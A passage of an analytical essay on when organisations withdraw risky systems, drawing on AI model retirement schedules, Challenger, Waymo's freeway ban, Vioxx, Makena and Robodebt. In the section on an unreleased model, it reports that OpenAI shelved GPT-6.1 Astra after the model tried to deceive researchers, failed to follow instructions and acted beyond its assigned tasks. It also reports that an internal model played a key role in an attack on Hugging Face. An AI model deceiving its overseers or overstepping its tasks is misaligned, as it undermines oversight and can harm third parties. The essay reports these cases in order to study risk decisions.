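If the deficit result is right, the sceptics' own data show that switching costs keep agencies open. The theory behind the data is also a problem for them, because it predicts that closures come soon after visible failures. For example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after a highly publicised crisis among the savings banks it regulated. Carpenter and Lewis did not test this prediction, so nobody knows how many of the 227 agencies ended without a public failure.

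### AI models with an end date

AI developers retire their models much faster than governments close agencies, and they publish the dates in advance. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and image generators, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Google publishes a table of retirement dates, though many are only the earliest possible dates. It gave about two months' warning for its Imagen 4 image models, according to a copy of its announcements on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

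| Model | Customers told | Shutdown | Notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 2 months | 15 months |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
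| OpenAI, o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 20 months |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| Google, Imagen 4 | 15 June 2026 | 17 August 2026 | 2 months | Not listed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | By July 2025 | 16 October 2026 at the earliest | Over a year | 16 months or more |

(The ages for Anthropic and OpenAI run from the date in each model's version name, which can be slightly earlier than its release.)

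Retirement dates are not always firm. In July 2025 Google listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it later postponed it by at least four months. The three months' notice OpenAI gave for GPT-4.1 appears to be half of what the company promises in its policy for a generally available model.

Developers' schedules for retiring models count against the stronger claims about dependence. Thousands of companies build software on these models, yet developers still move customers to new ones every year, which they could not do if dependence on one model made it impossible to remove. Customers who know that a model will last only a year or two also have a reason to keep their prompts and tests in good order.

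The retirements are weaker evidence of how people respond to risk. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains one round of shutdowns as a way to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and says that fewer people were using the older models. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Both companies also describe their newer models as safer, but neither gives a newly discovered danger as the reason for these shutdowns.

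The notice periods suit a planned upgrade better than an urgent risk. If the insurer gave its own departments six months' warning before switching off the claims model, the expected harm during the wait would be €2 million, compared with about €0.7 million for 60 days' warning. OpenAI's safety exception would allow a quicker shutdown, but customers would lose the preparation time that makes ordinary retirements go smoothly.

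### Why organisations abandon AI projects

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies for systems that organisations had given up for any reason. They found 91 cases between 2016 and 2025. In 77 of these (85%), the organisation had already put the system into use. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, played a part in 81 cases. In about half of the cases, the organisation was responding to outsiders such as angry users, campaigners or journalists.

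So organisations do stop AI systems that people are using, and not only a few famous chatbots. But most of these systems are in the database because people had already complained about them publicly, so few can have been cases where nothing had visibly gone wrong. The 91 are only 4% of the entries. That figure isn't a rate of withdrawal, because many entries concern faults too small to justify removing anything, and because the search relied on key words in the database's description of how each organisation responded.

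Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. The respondents described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, most of them before deployment. Technical problems, a lack of money or skilled staff, and changes in what the organisation wanted were more common reasons than ethics, which few respondents mentioned. Most knew of no formal process for deciding whether to stop.

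Most of these projects ended because the benefit *B* in the rule for withdrawal turned out to be small. A risky system that also disappoints may therefore be withdrawn without anyone having to persuade others that it is too risky. Stanford University's language model Alpaca may be an example. Critics had raised concerns about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining the model when explaining why the university took it down. If a risky system works well and saves money, someone would still have to make the case that it is too risky.

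### A model that OpenAI never released

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October but decided against it because of its own test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

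This is good evidence against a simple version of the psychological view. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and people expected it to work without human help much better than its predecessor could. Neither the money spent nor the competition from other developers was enough to make the company release it. No customer had suffered an accident with the model, but OpenAI was under unusual pressure because the European Commission's spokesman had raised the possibility of a recall 17 days earlier.

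However, shelving a model is much easier than withdrawing one. No customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it caused little or no disruption, and OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra. A better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, according to the release dates on endoflife.date. The decision mainly meant a delay for OpenAI, whereas withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have taken a working product away from paying customers.

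An earlier pause was even shorter. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" hacking abilities, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. OpenAI has also switched off an unreleased model it was running internally, but only after the model had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

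These decisions show that developers can act on a warning when they have little to lose by doing so, but we can't infer what the same developers would do if they found the same faults six months after launch.

### Replacement as against withdrawal

Many of the agency terminations that sceptics count are replacements. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining work to a new board within the Department of Transportation. Lewis writes that this is the usual pattern, and that the government seldom gives up an activity once a law has established it. He counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. Boin and colleagues also counted mergers and splits.

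Lewis found that agencies' risk of termination was more than twice as high in wartime, which he attributes to presidents moving agencies and duties around to prepare for the conflict. These moves change who does the work without reducing what the government does. The 59% is therefore an upper limit on the share of agencies whose work ended, and the true share could be far lower.

Three science agencies in the Interior Department show the range of outcomes. Republicans promised to close all three before they won Congress in 1994.

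| Agency | What happened | Withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines | Congress ended the agency and most of its functions, and over 1,200 people lost their jobs | Yes, for the most part |
| National Biological Service | Most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey | No |
| Geological Survey | Survived | No |

The Bureau of Mines supports the sceptics better than the overall percentage does. According to Boin and colleagues, Congress cut off its money and dismantled it within three months. But the decision to close it was slow to come. The bureau had already survived for 22 years alongside another agency with the same job of making mines safer.

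AI retirements are even more clearly replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend a successor for every model in their retirement tables, and the successor is usually more capable. On 1 December 2026 Google announced "automatic routing" for its Gemini 2.5 models, which may let customers' existing software keep working, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI may also let a customer pay for dedicated computers to keep using a retired model, and Anthropic preserves its old models' weights and hopes to make the models publicly available again.

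Replacing a model does not help when the danger comes from what models can do, even if the new model lacks the old one's faults, because newer models can usually do more. A company that retired every model after a year could still be running a more dangerous one each year. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

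A model can be hard to retire even when it has a named successor, as when users of GPT-4o objected to OpenAI replacing it. A developer should expect more resistance when it has no replacement to offer.

### What a fair count would include

A fair count would start with deployed systems for which somebody had found serious evidence of risk, and include those that organisations kept, for comparison with the withdrawals. Researchers would need to record whether an accident had already become public, and follow each case long enough to see whether the activity ended, moved to a similar system or started again.

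Suppose developers retire 60 out of 100 models. They replace 50 with newer versions, drop six because hardly anyone uses them, and withdraw four because of a risk, three of those after a public accident. The overall retirement rate is 60%. Suppose also that tests had found serious risks in ten of the 100 models without any public accident, and developers withdrew only one of those ten. The withdrawal rate for models with a known risk but no public accident is then 10%. If tests had found such risks in only two models, that rate would be 50%, while the overall retirement rate would still be 60%.

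Researchers would also have to decide how to count partial and temporary withdrawals. Chappidi and Singh left out systems that organisations had changed or later brought back. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Removing the riskiest function may be enough to count as withdrawal. Leaving out all such cases would understate how willing organisations are to withdraw systems, while counting every suspension, however brief, would overstate it.

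Nobody appears to have made a count like this. Lewis knew how many agencies survived, but not which of them had shown signs of danger. The retirement tables give exact dates but no information about risk. Chappidi and Singh recorded people's reasons for stopping, but they note that organisations rarely document abandoned projects well, and that public sources mostly describe systems that have already caused controversy.

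Their survey comes closest to covering both the projects that were stopped and those that should have been. Besides the 12 abandoned projects, respondents described five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had continued. Taken literally, this means that organisations stopped 12 of the 17 projects they should have stopped, or 71%, which would support the sceptics. But the sample is tiny, the respondents were volunteers who judged their own employers, and most of the 12 projects had never reached users.

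Europe may produce better data once the AI Act's duty to suspend and report risky systems takes effect. Regulators could then count the suspensions and check a year later how many of the systems were back in use. The count would still leave out deployers that saw the same warning signs, kept the system running and told nobody.

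## How much a record without accidents shows, and whether statistics alone get a product withdrawn

A deployer that keeps a system running after a bad test result can usually point to two or three years of use without an accident. In the rule for withdrawal, this is an argument that *p*, the chance of serious harm, is small. The argument's strength depends on how many chances the system has had to fail, and people often give it more weight than the arithmetic supports.

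### The rule of three

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a formula for how common a complication could be when they have never seen it. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. This is often called the rule of three. A surgeon who has done 100 operations of one kind without a death therefore can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

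The formula takes one step to derive. If each trial carries a chance *r* of an accident, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

**(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well when *n* is above 30, and the first row of this table uses the full formula instead.

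| Clean record | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 years, counting each year as one trial | 63% a year |
| 50 years | 6% a year |
| 150 years | 2% a year |
| 10,000 insurance claims, each checked for errors | 0.03% per claim |

The insurer's tests suggested a 2% yearly chance of a serious failure in its claims model. Three years without one can't confirm or contradict that figure, since they would also be unsurprising if the true chance were 20%. The insurer would need about 150 such years to show with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than 2%.

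Self-driving cars have many more chances to fail, but the failures that matter most are also very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that such cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. They based this on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to make the same comparison.

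*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance. The bound is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, but that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the record began.

### What three quiet years should change

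Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes those earlier beliefs into account. Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that a system carries no risk of disaster and that it carries a 5% risk every year. Three years pass without a disaster. This was certain to happen if the system is safe, and had an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) if it is risky. The probability that the system is risky is now:

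**(0.5 × 0.857) / (0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.46**

Three years without an accident should therefore lower the board's estimate from 50% to 46%. Ten such years would lower it to 37%, and it would take 58 to bring the estimate below 5%.

Now suppose the board also commissions a test that risky systems fail 80% of the time and safe ones only 10%, and the system fails. A failure is eight times as likely from a risky system, so the probability that this one is risky rises from 46% to 87%. The system would have to run for about 41 years without a disaster to cancel out that one result, far longer than any AI model in use today has been running. The figures are invented, but one failed test will outweigh many years without a disaster whenever disasters are rare and the test is reasonably good.

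A critic could fairly object that the board had no basis for its even odds. With so few data, the starting belief largely determines the result. Relying on the upper bound isn't safer, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who treat the bound as a cautious estimate can go wrong when they use it in a later decision, and that they should use everything they know instead. If the insurer put the 63% bound from its three clean years into the rule for withdrawal, it would get an expected harm of €126 million a year, and by that reasoning it should switch off almost any new system.

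### When a clean record is good evidence

A clean record can be strong evidence when the system gets many chances to fail. If the 5% risk in the board's example applied to each day instead of each year, two clean months would bring the probability that the system is risky below 5%. People can soon trust spam filters and address checkers on this basis, because a bad one makes mistakes within hours.

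The chances also have to be independent, and with AI they often aren't. Suppose a model has handled a million claims correctly but contains a fault that appears only when a new type of policy comes on sale. The million claims tested its everyday accuracy but not that fault, and once the policy is on sale the model may get thousands of claims wrong in a row. For faults of this kind, the insurer has had only as many trials as it has had new policies, perhaps three or four.

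A record without accidents also loses value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much an old record is worth in a new setting. In their worked example, a self-driving car has handled winter traffic situations without failing and now drives in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, on deliberately cautious assumptions, 1,000 clean winter situations are worth only about 120 clean summer ones. The car's software stays the same in this example, whereas AI models and the ways people use them change all the time, so a model's record loses value faster than most.

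A clean record is also weak evidence unless someone is looking for errors. If nobody at the insurer checks a sample of refused claims, the record shows only that no customer has complained enough to get the insurer's attention.

### Why near misses reassure people

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. People rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed differently from both. They did so even though a near miss should make people more worried, because it shows one way an accident can happen.

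In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments, people who learned of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. The near miss made the situation feel less dangerous but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the chance of failure, so they don't seem to have been simply updating their estimates, as the board did in the Bayesian example. Better statistics may therefore not be enough to correct the mistake, because a manager can know the right figure and still feel safe.

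Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The first reading seems to come more naturally. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, a commentary for safety professionals, describes the research as "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring.

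If a model issues a dangerous command and a second safeguard blocks it, as the designers intended, the event is partly reassuring because the safeguard worked. If the command fails only because the target server happens to be down for maintenance, the event isn't reassuring at all. People inside an organisation can argue for years over which kind of event they have seen.

### Challenger

NASA's engineers had such an argument about the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one.

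The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed what followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The engineers worked out how deep the damage could go and concluded that the ring would still seal, and that the second ring would hold if it didn't. So the shuttle flew again. When it returned from later flights with more damage, they analysed that too and widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each step looked small next to the one before, and each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis.

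On the evening of 27 January 1986, freezing weather was forecast for the next day's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

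The evidence against launching Challenger was stronger than anyone made it look the night before the launch. O-rings had been damaged on warm flights as well as cold ones, so the damaged flights alone showed no clear link to temperature. The link became clear when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four of the colder flights.

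The shuttle had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. That record was compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that NASA's management put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

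Vaughan argues that people at NASA mostly followed the rules, wrote everything down, and sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. This doesn't fit neatly with the view that managers kept quiet to protect their careers. The presidential commission put more weight on pressure to keep to the launch schedule and on managers who failed to pass on warnings. Both explanations can be true, since schedule pressure makes people more willing to accept a reassuring analysis. In Vaughan's account, good procedures didn't help, which is worrying for AI. A company can log every dangerous action a model takes, investigate each one, and gradually come to regard such actions as normal.

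### A ban without an accident

On 11 November 2026, after a series of near misses, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from every freeway in the state. According to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities too.

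Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its robotaxis had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

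The DMV's decision is consistent with those figures, which are averages over everything the cars do. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, and a car can be much safer than a human driver on city streets and still handle closed lanes badly. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles may have been driven by cars that differ from today's.

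The absence of collisions also doesn't show that entering a closed lane is fairly harmless. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for Waymo's latest recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If those 11 were independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a collision each time would be about 24%. They probably weren't fully independent, so the record is even weaker evidence than that. One collision with a road crew could kill several people.

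So a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. It had several advantages, however, that someone worried about an AI model in an office would lack:

- The near misses happened in public. A video of the San Francisco incident circulated widely online in the days around the ban, although the DMV based its finding mainly on the construction zones.
- Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and failed. Similar incidents in May led it to pause freeway rides and, as Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reports, to recall its cars. It began bringing the rides back in late July.
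- The DMV could remove the dangerous part and leave the rest. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and passengers who need a freeway can take a taxi with a driver.

Under the rule for withdrawal, *B* and *S* were both small, and the near misses had raised *p*. Most explanations for why organisations keep risky systems would predict action here. But it took two rounds, which may be more telling. In the spring Waymo's cars had entered closed construction zones more than a dozen times, and the company was carrying passengers on freeways again about ten weeks after the May incidents.

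The ban is temporary. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) lists what Waymo must demonstrate before it can return, including that its cars can safely detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo still had no fix for the closed-lane problem.

### Vioxx and the missing comparison

People could watch a Waymo car drive into a construction site, but a drug can harm thousands of patients without any doctor seeing anything unusual. If statistics alone can get a product withdrawn, it should happen in medicine.

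Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs, and in 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed that it was. The trial also recorded 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and four among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The first published version reported only 17 of the 20, and the journal later criticised the omission. At the trial's rate, a doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would expect to see one heart attack in about three years, and would have no reason to blame the drug.

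Merck argued that Vioxx was harmless to the heart and that naproxen protected it, much as aspirin does. The trial couldn't settle this because it had no placebo group. For Merck to be right, naproxen had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, which wasn't impossible but is more than anyone has shown aspirin to do. In April 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added the heart attack findings to the drug's label. Vioxx stayed on sale and earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003.

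A second trial then made the missing comparison, between Vioxx and a placebo, in about 2,600 people. Its purpose was to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. The trial's safety board advised stopping the trial, and on 30 September 2004, about a week after learning of the results, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Merck's shares fell by more than a quarter that day.

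No public disaster happened between 2000 and 2004, but Merck lost its alternative explanation. This is good evidence that a clear enough statistical result can get even a product worth billions withdrawn without a visible failure. Fear of lawsuits may have hurried the decision, and patients had plenty of other painkillers.

Vioxx is also evidence of how much harm a drug can do while results about its safety are unclear. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in the order they became available. They found that by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx already had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.3. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between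 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Makena

In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, under a fast procedure for drugs that meet a serious need. The FDA relied on a trial of 463 women in which 36% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who did not. As a condition of approval, the manufacturer had to run a larger trial to confirm the benefit.

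The results of that trial came out in March 2019 and showed almost no difference between Makena and placebo. Among the 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, the manufacturer asked for a hearing, and in October 2022 a second panel voted 14 to 1 in favor of withdrawal. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, four years after the trial's results came out.

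The drug's defenders had reasonable arguments. Most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and were at lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still have worked for higher-risk patients, few of whom were in the second trial. It was also the only approved drug for the purpose, and doctors didn't want to tell frightened patients that they had nothing to offer. People seem to find it hard to give up the only available treatment, even when it may be no better than no treatment.

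Makena was not known to be especially dangerous, so the delay in withdrawing it probably did less damage than the delay over Vioxx. But the FDA had good data, strong powers and a manufacturer that had agreed in advance to the deciding test, and these were still not enough to get the drug withdrawn promptly.

### A treatment that nobody owned

In 2001 a trial at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, found that surgical patients in intensive care died less often if staff used insulin to keep their blood sugar within a tight, normal range. Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Other hospitals began to copy the practice. In 2009 a much larger international trial, NICE-SUGAR, found the opposite. Of about 6,000 patients, 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those under looser control.

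*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Niven and colleagues, 2015) examined how hospitals reacted, using records of more than 350,000 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, about 17% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. Afterwards that share grew by a relative 1.7% every quarter, and the share with dangerously low blood sugar also grew. After NICE-SUGAR, neither share fell noticeably.

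Stopping would have been easy, since the units didn't need new equipment or staff to relax a target, and no company stood to lose a product. That counts against dependence as the explanation, and against the simplest version of the incentive view. Omission bias may have played a part, since keeping the target required no decision. Staff also couldn't have seen the harm from their own ward. In a unit treating 200 such patients a year, tight control would mean about 55 deaths instead of 50, and the number varies by more than that through chance alone.

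Niven and colleagues measured patients' blood sugar, not the hospitals' written targets, so some units may have changed their policy without much effect on the averages. Three years may also be too short to see a change, because the practice had spread slowly. Still, Merck could end the use of Vioxx with one announcement, while tight blood-sugar control would end only when each hospital decided to stop.

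| Product or practice | Statistical evidence | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, 2000 | More heart attacks than on another drug | Merck, FDA | On sale for four more years |
| Vioxx, 2004 | More heart attacks and strokes than on placebo | Merck, FDA | Withdrawn in about a week |
| Makena, 2019 | No benefit over placebo | Manufacturer, FDA | Withdrawn after four years |
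| Tight blood-sugar control, 2009 | More deaths than under looser control | Each hospital | No clear decline by 2012 |

### Most withdrawals start with individual patients

Famous cases like these may mislead. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) listed every medicine they could find that a country had withdrawn for safety reasons between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years. A quarter took 15 years or more, and the delays did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide.

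In 72% of drug withdrawals, the evidence consisted of reports about individual patients. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. This makes sense, because liver failure in a healthy 30-year-old who has just started a new drug is more alarming than a heart attack in a 65-year-old. Medicine has the best statistics of any field discussed here, yet most drug withdrawals have followed harm that a doctor could notice in individual patients.

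The six-year figure needs some care because a single early report is often a coincidence, and a regulator that acted on every one would remove many good drugs. The list also leaves out drugs that stayed on the market despite worrying statistics, so it can't show how often such statistics fail to lead to a withdrawal.

### What AI would need

The evidence against Vioxx depended on a control group and a product that stayed the same, and AI mostly lacks both. When a bank gives all its staff the same assistant in the same week, nobody can tell later which mistakes the staff would have made anyway. The tablets that Merck sold in 2004 contained the same drug as those in the 2000 trial, so results could build up over four years, whereas an AI developer can answer a bad result by pointing out that it has since updated the model. Drug makers also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a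 drug, and the regulator can withdraw that approval. Most AI systems go into use without such approval, and legal powers to recall them are newer and less tested.

Some of this would be easy to fix. The insurer could send 10,000 randomly chosen claims to its model and 10,000 to human handlers, then have experts check all the refusals without knowing which came from the model. If the handlers wrongly refused 100 customers and the model 150, a gap that large would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of occurring if the two methods were equally good. The insurer could have this kind of result, like the one that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx in 2004, within weeks.

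Trials like this work only for harms that happen often enough to count. They couldn't measure the chance that an AI agent breaks into a power company's computers, which might be one in several million tasks and would depend on circumstances that no trial included. For such risks, the best data would be the number of near misses per task, reported so that outsiders could see whether the rate was rising. A developer could also limit a new model to a few users at first and admit more as its clean record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, in which each stage of safe driving supports a cautious prediction about the next. After every major update, the developer would have to repeat at least part of this process.

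To learn whether developers and deployers act on such evidence, researchers would also need a record of when each of them first saw it. Because the Vioxx trials had published results, researchers could work out that the drug stayed on sale for more than four years after the first warning. AI companies make many of their most worrying discoveries in private tests and internal logs. If they had to register serious findings with a date, as drug companies register trials, outsiders could compare how long models stay in use after a clear statistical warning and after a public accident.

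## Whether early warnings get automated government systems stopped

Governments leave a better record than AI companies of who knew what and when, at least after a scandal, because a public inquiry can make officials hand over old memos and answer questions about them. For five automated systems in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, we know roughly when somebody first had good evidence of a fault, when the faulty practice ended, who forced it to stop, and what reasons officials gave for continuing.

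Two of the five systems are not AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple division, and Britain's Horizon is accounting software. The other three, all Dutch, are models trained on past cases to select which benefit claims to check. The two non-AI systems are still useful examples because the reasons for keeping them had little to do with how the software worked.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid since 2010–11. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. The department divided that total evenly across the year, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

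Suppose a woman honestly claims benefits for six months while she has no income, then takes a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000 over the rest of the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight she claimed. The department would ask her to repay money she had been entitled to, unless she could produce payslips that might be several years old.

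In June 2014, officials set out the scheme in a minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle. That November, the separate Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Social Services did not pass the advice on, the broadcaster SBS reports, and Human Services launched the scheme in 2015.

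More warnings followed, including heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the later inquiry he had raised concerns in 2017. In September 2017, lawyers at Social Services asked for advice that would justify averaging even though its lawfulness was in question, according to Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023). A law firm concluded in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left that advice as a draft.

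From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected debts based on averaged income in individual cases. The department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. That March, a government solicitor advised that the scheme was probably unlawful, and the department then dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the scheme continued for months afterwards.

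The scheme ended because of another court case, which Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and about a week later the court declared Amato's debt unlawful. A class action ended in 2020 with the government repaying more than A$751 million and adding A$112 million in compensation for about 400,000 people.

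The main recorded reason for starting and keeping Robodebt was money, since the government had counted the expected savings in its budget. In the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes contrasts governments that willingly support people in need with those that treat them mainly as a cost to reduce. In the rule for withdrawal, savings count towards *B*, the benefit lost by stopping. But much of Robodebt's apparent benefit was money taken from people who did not owe it, so the scheme looked valuable only if their losses were left out.

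### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a model to score applications by risk, and staff examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones and adapted to its own results without meaningful human oversight, which Amnesty describes as a discriminatory loop. If staff check more foreign parents, they will find more mistakes among them, and a model trained on those checks will rate foreign parents as even riskier.

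People did much of the damage after the model had selected a family. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove a €500 payment to its childminder might owe all €10,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into financial trouble this way, and some lost their homes.

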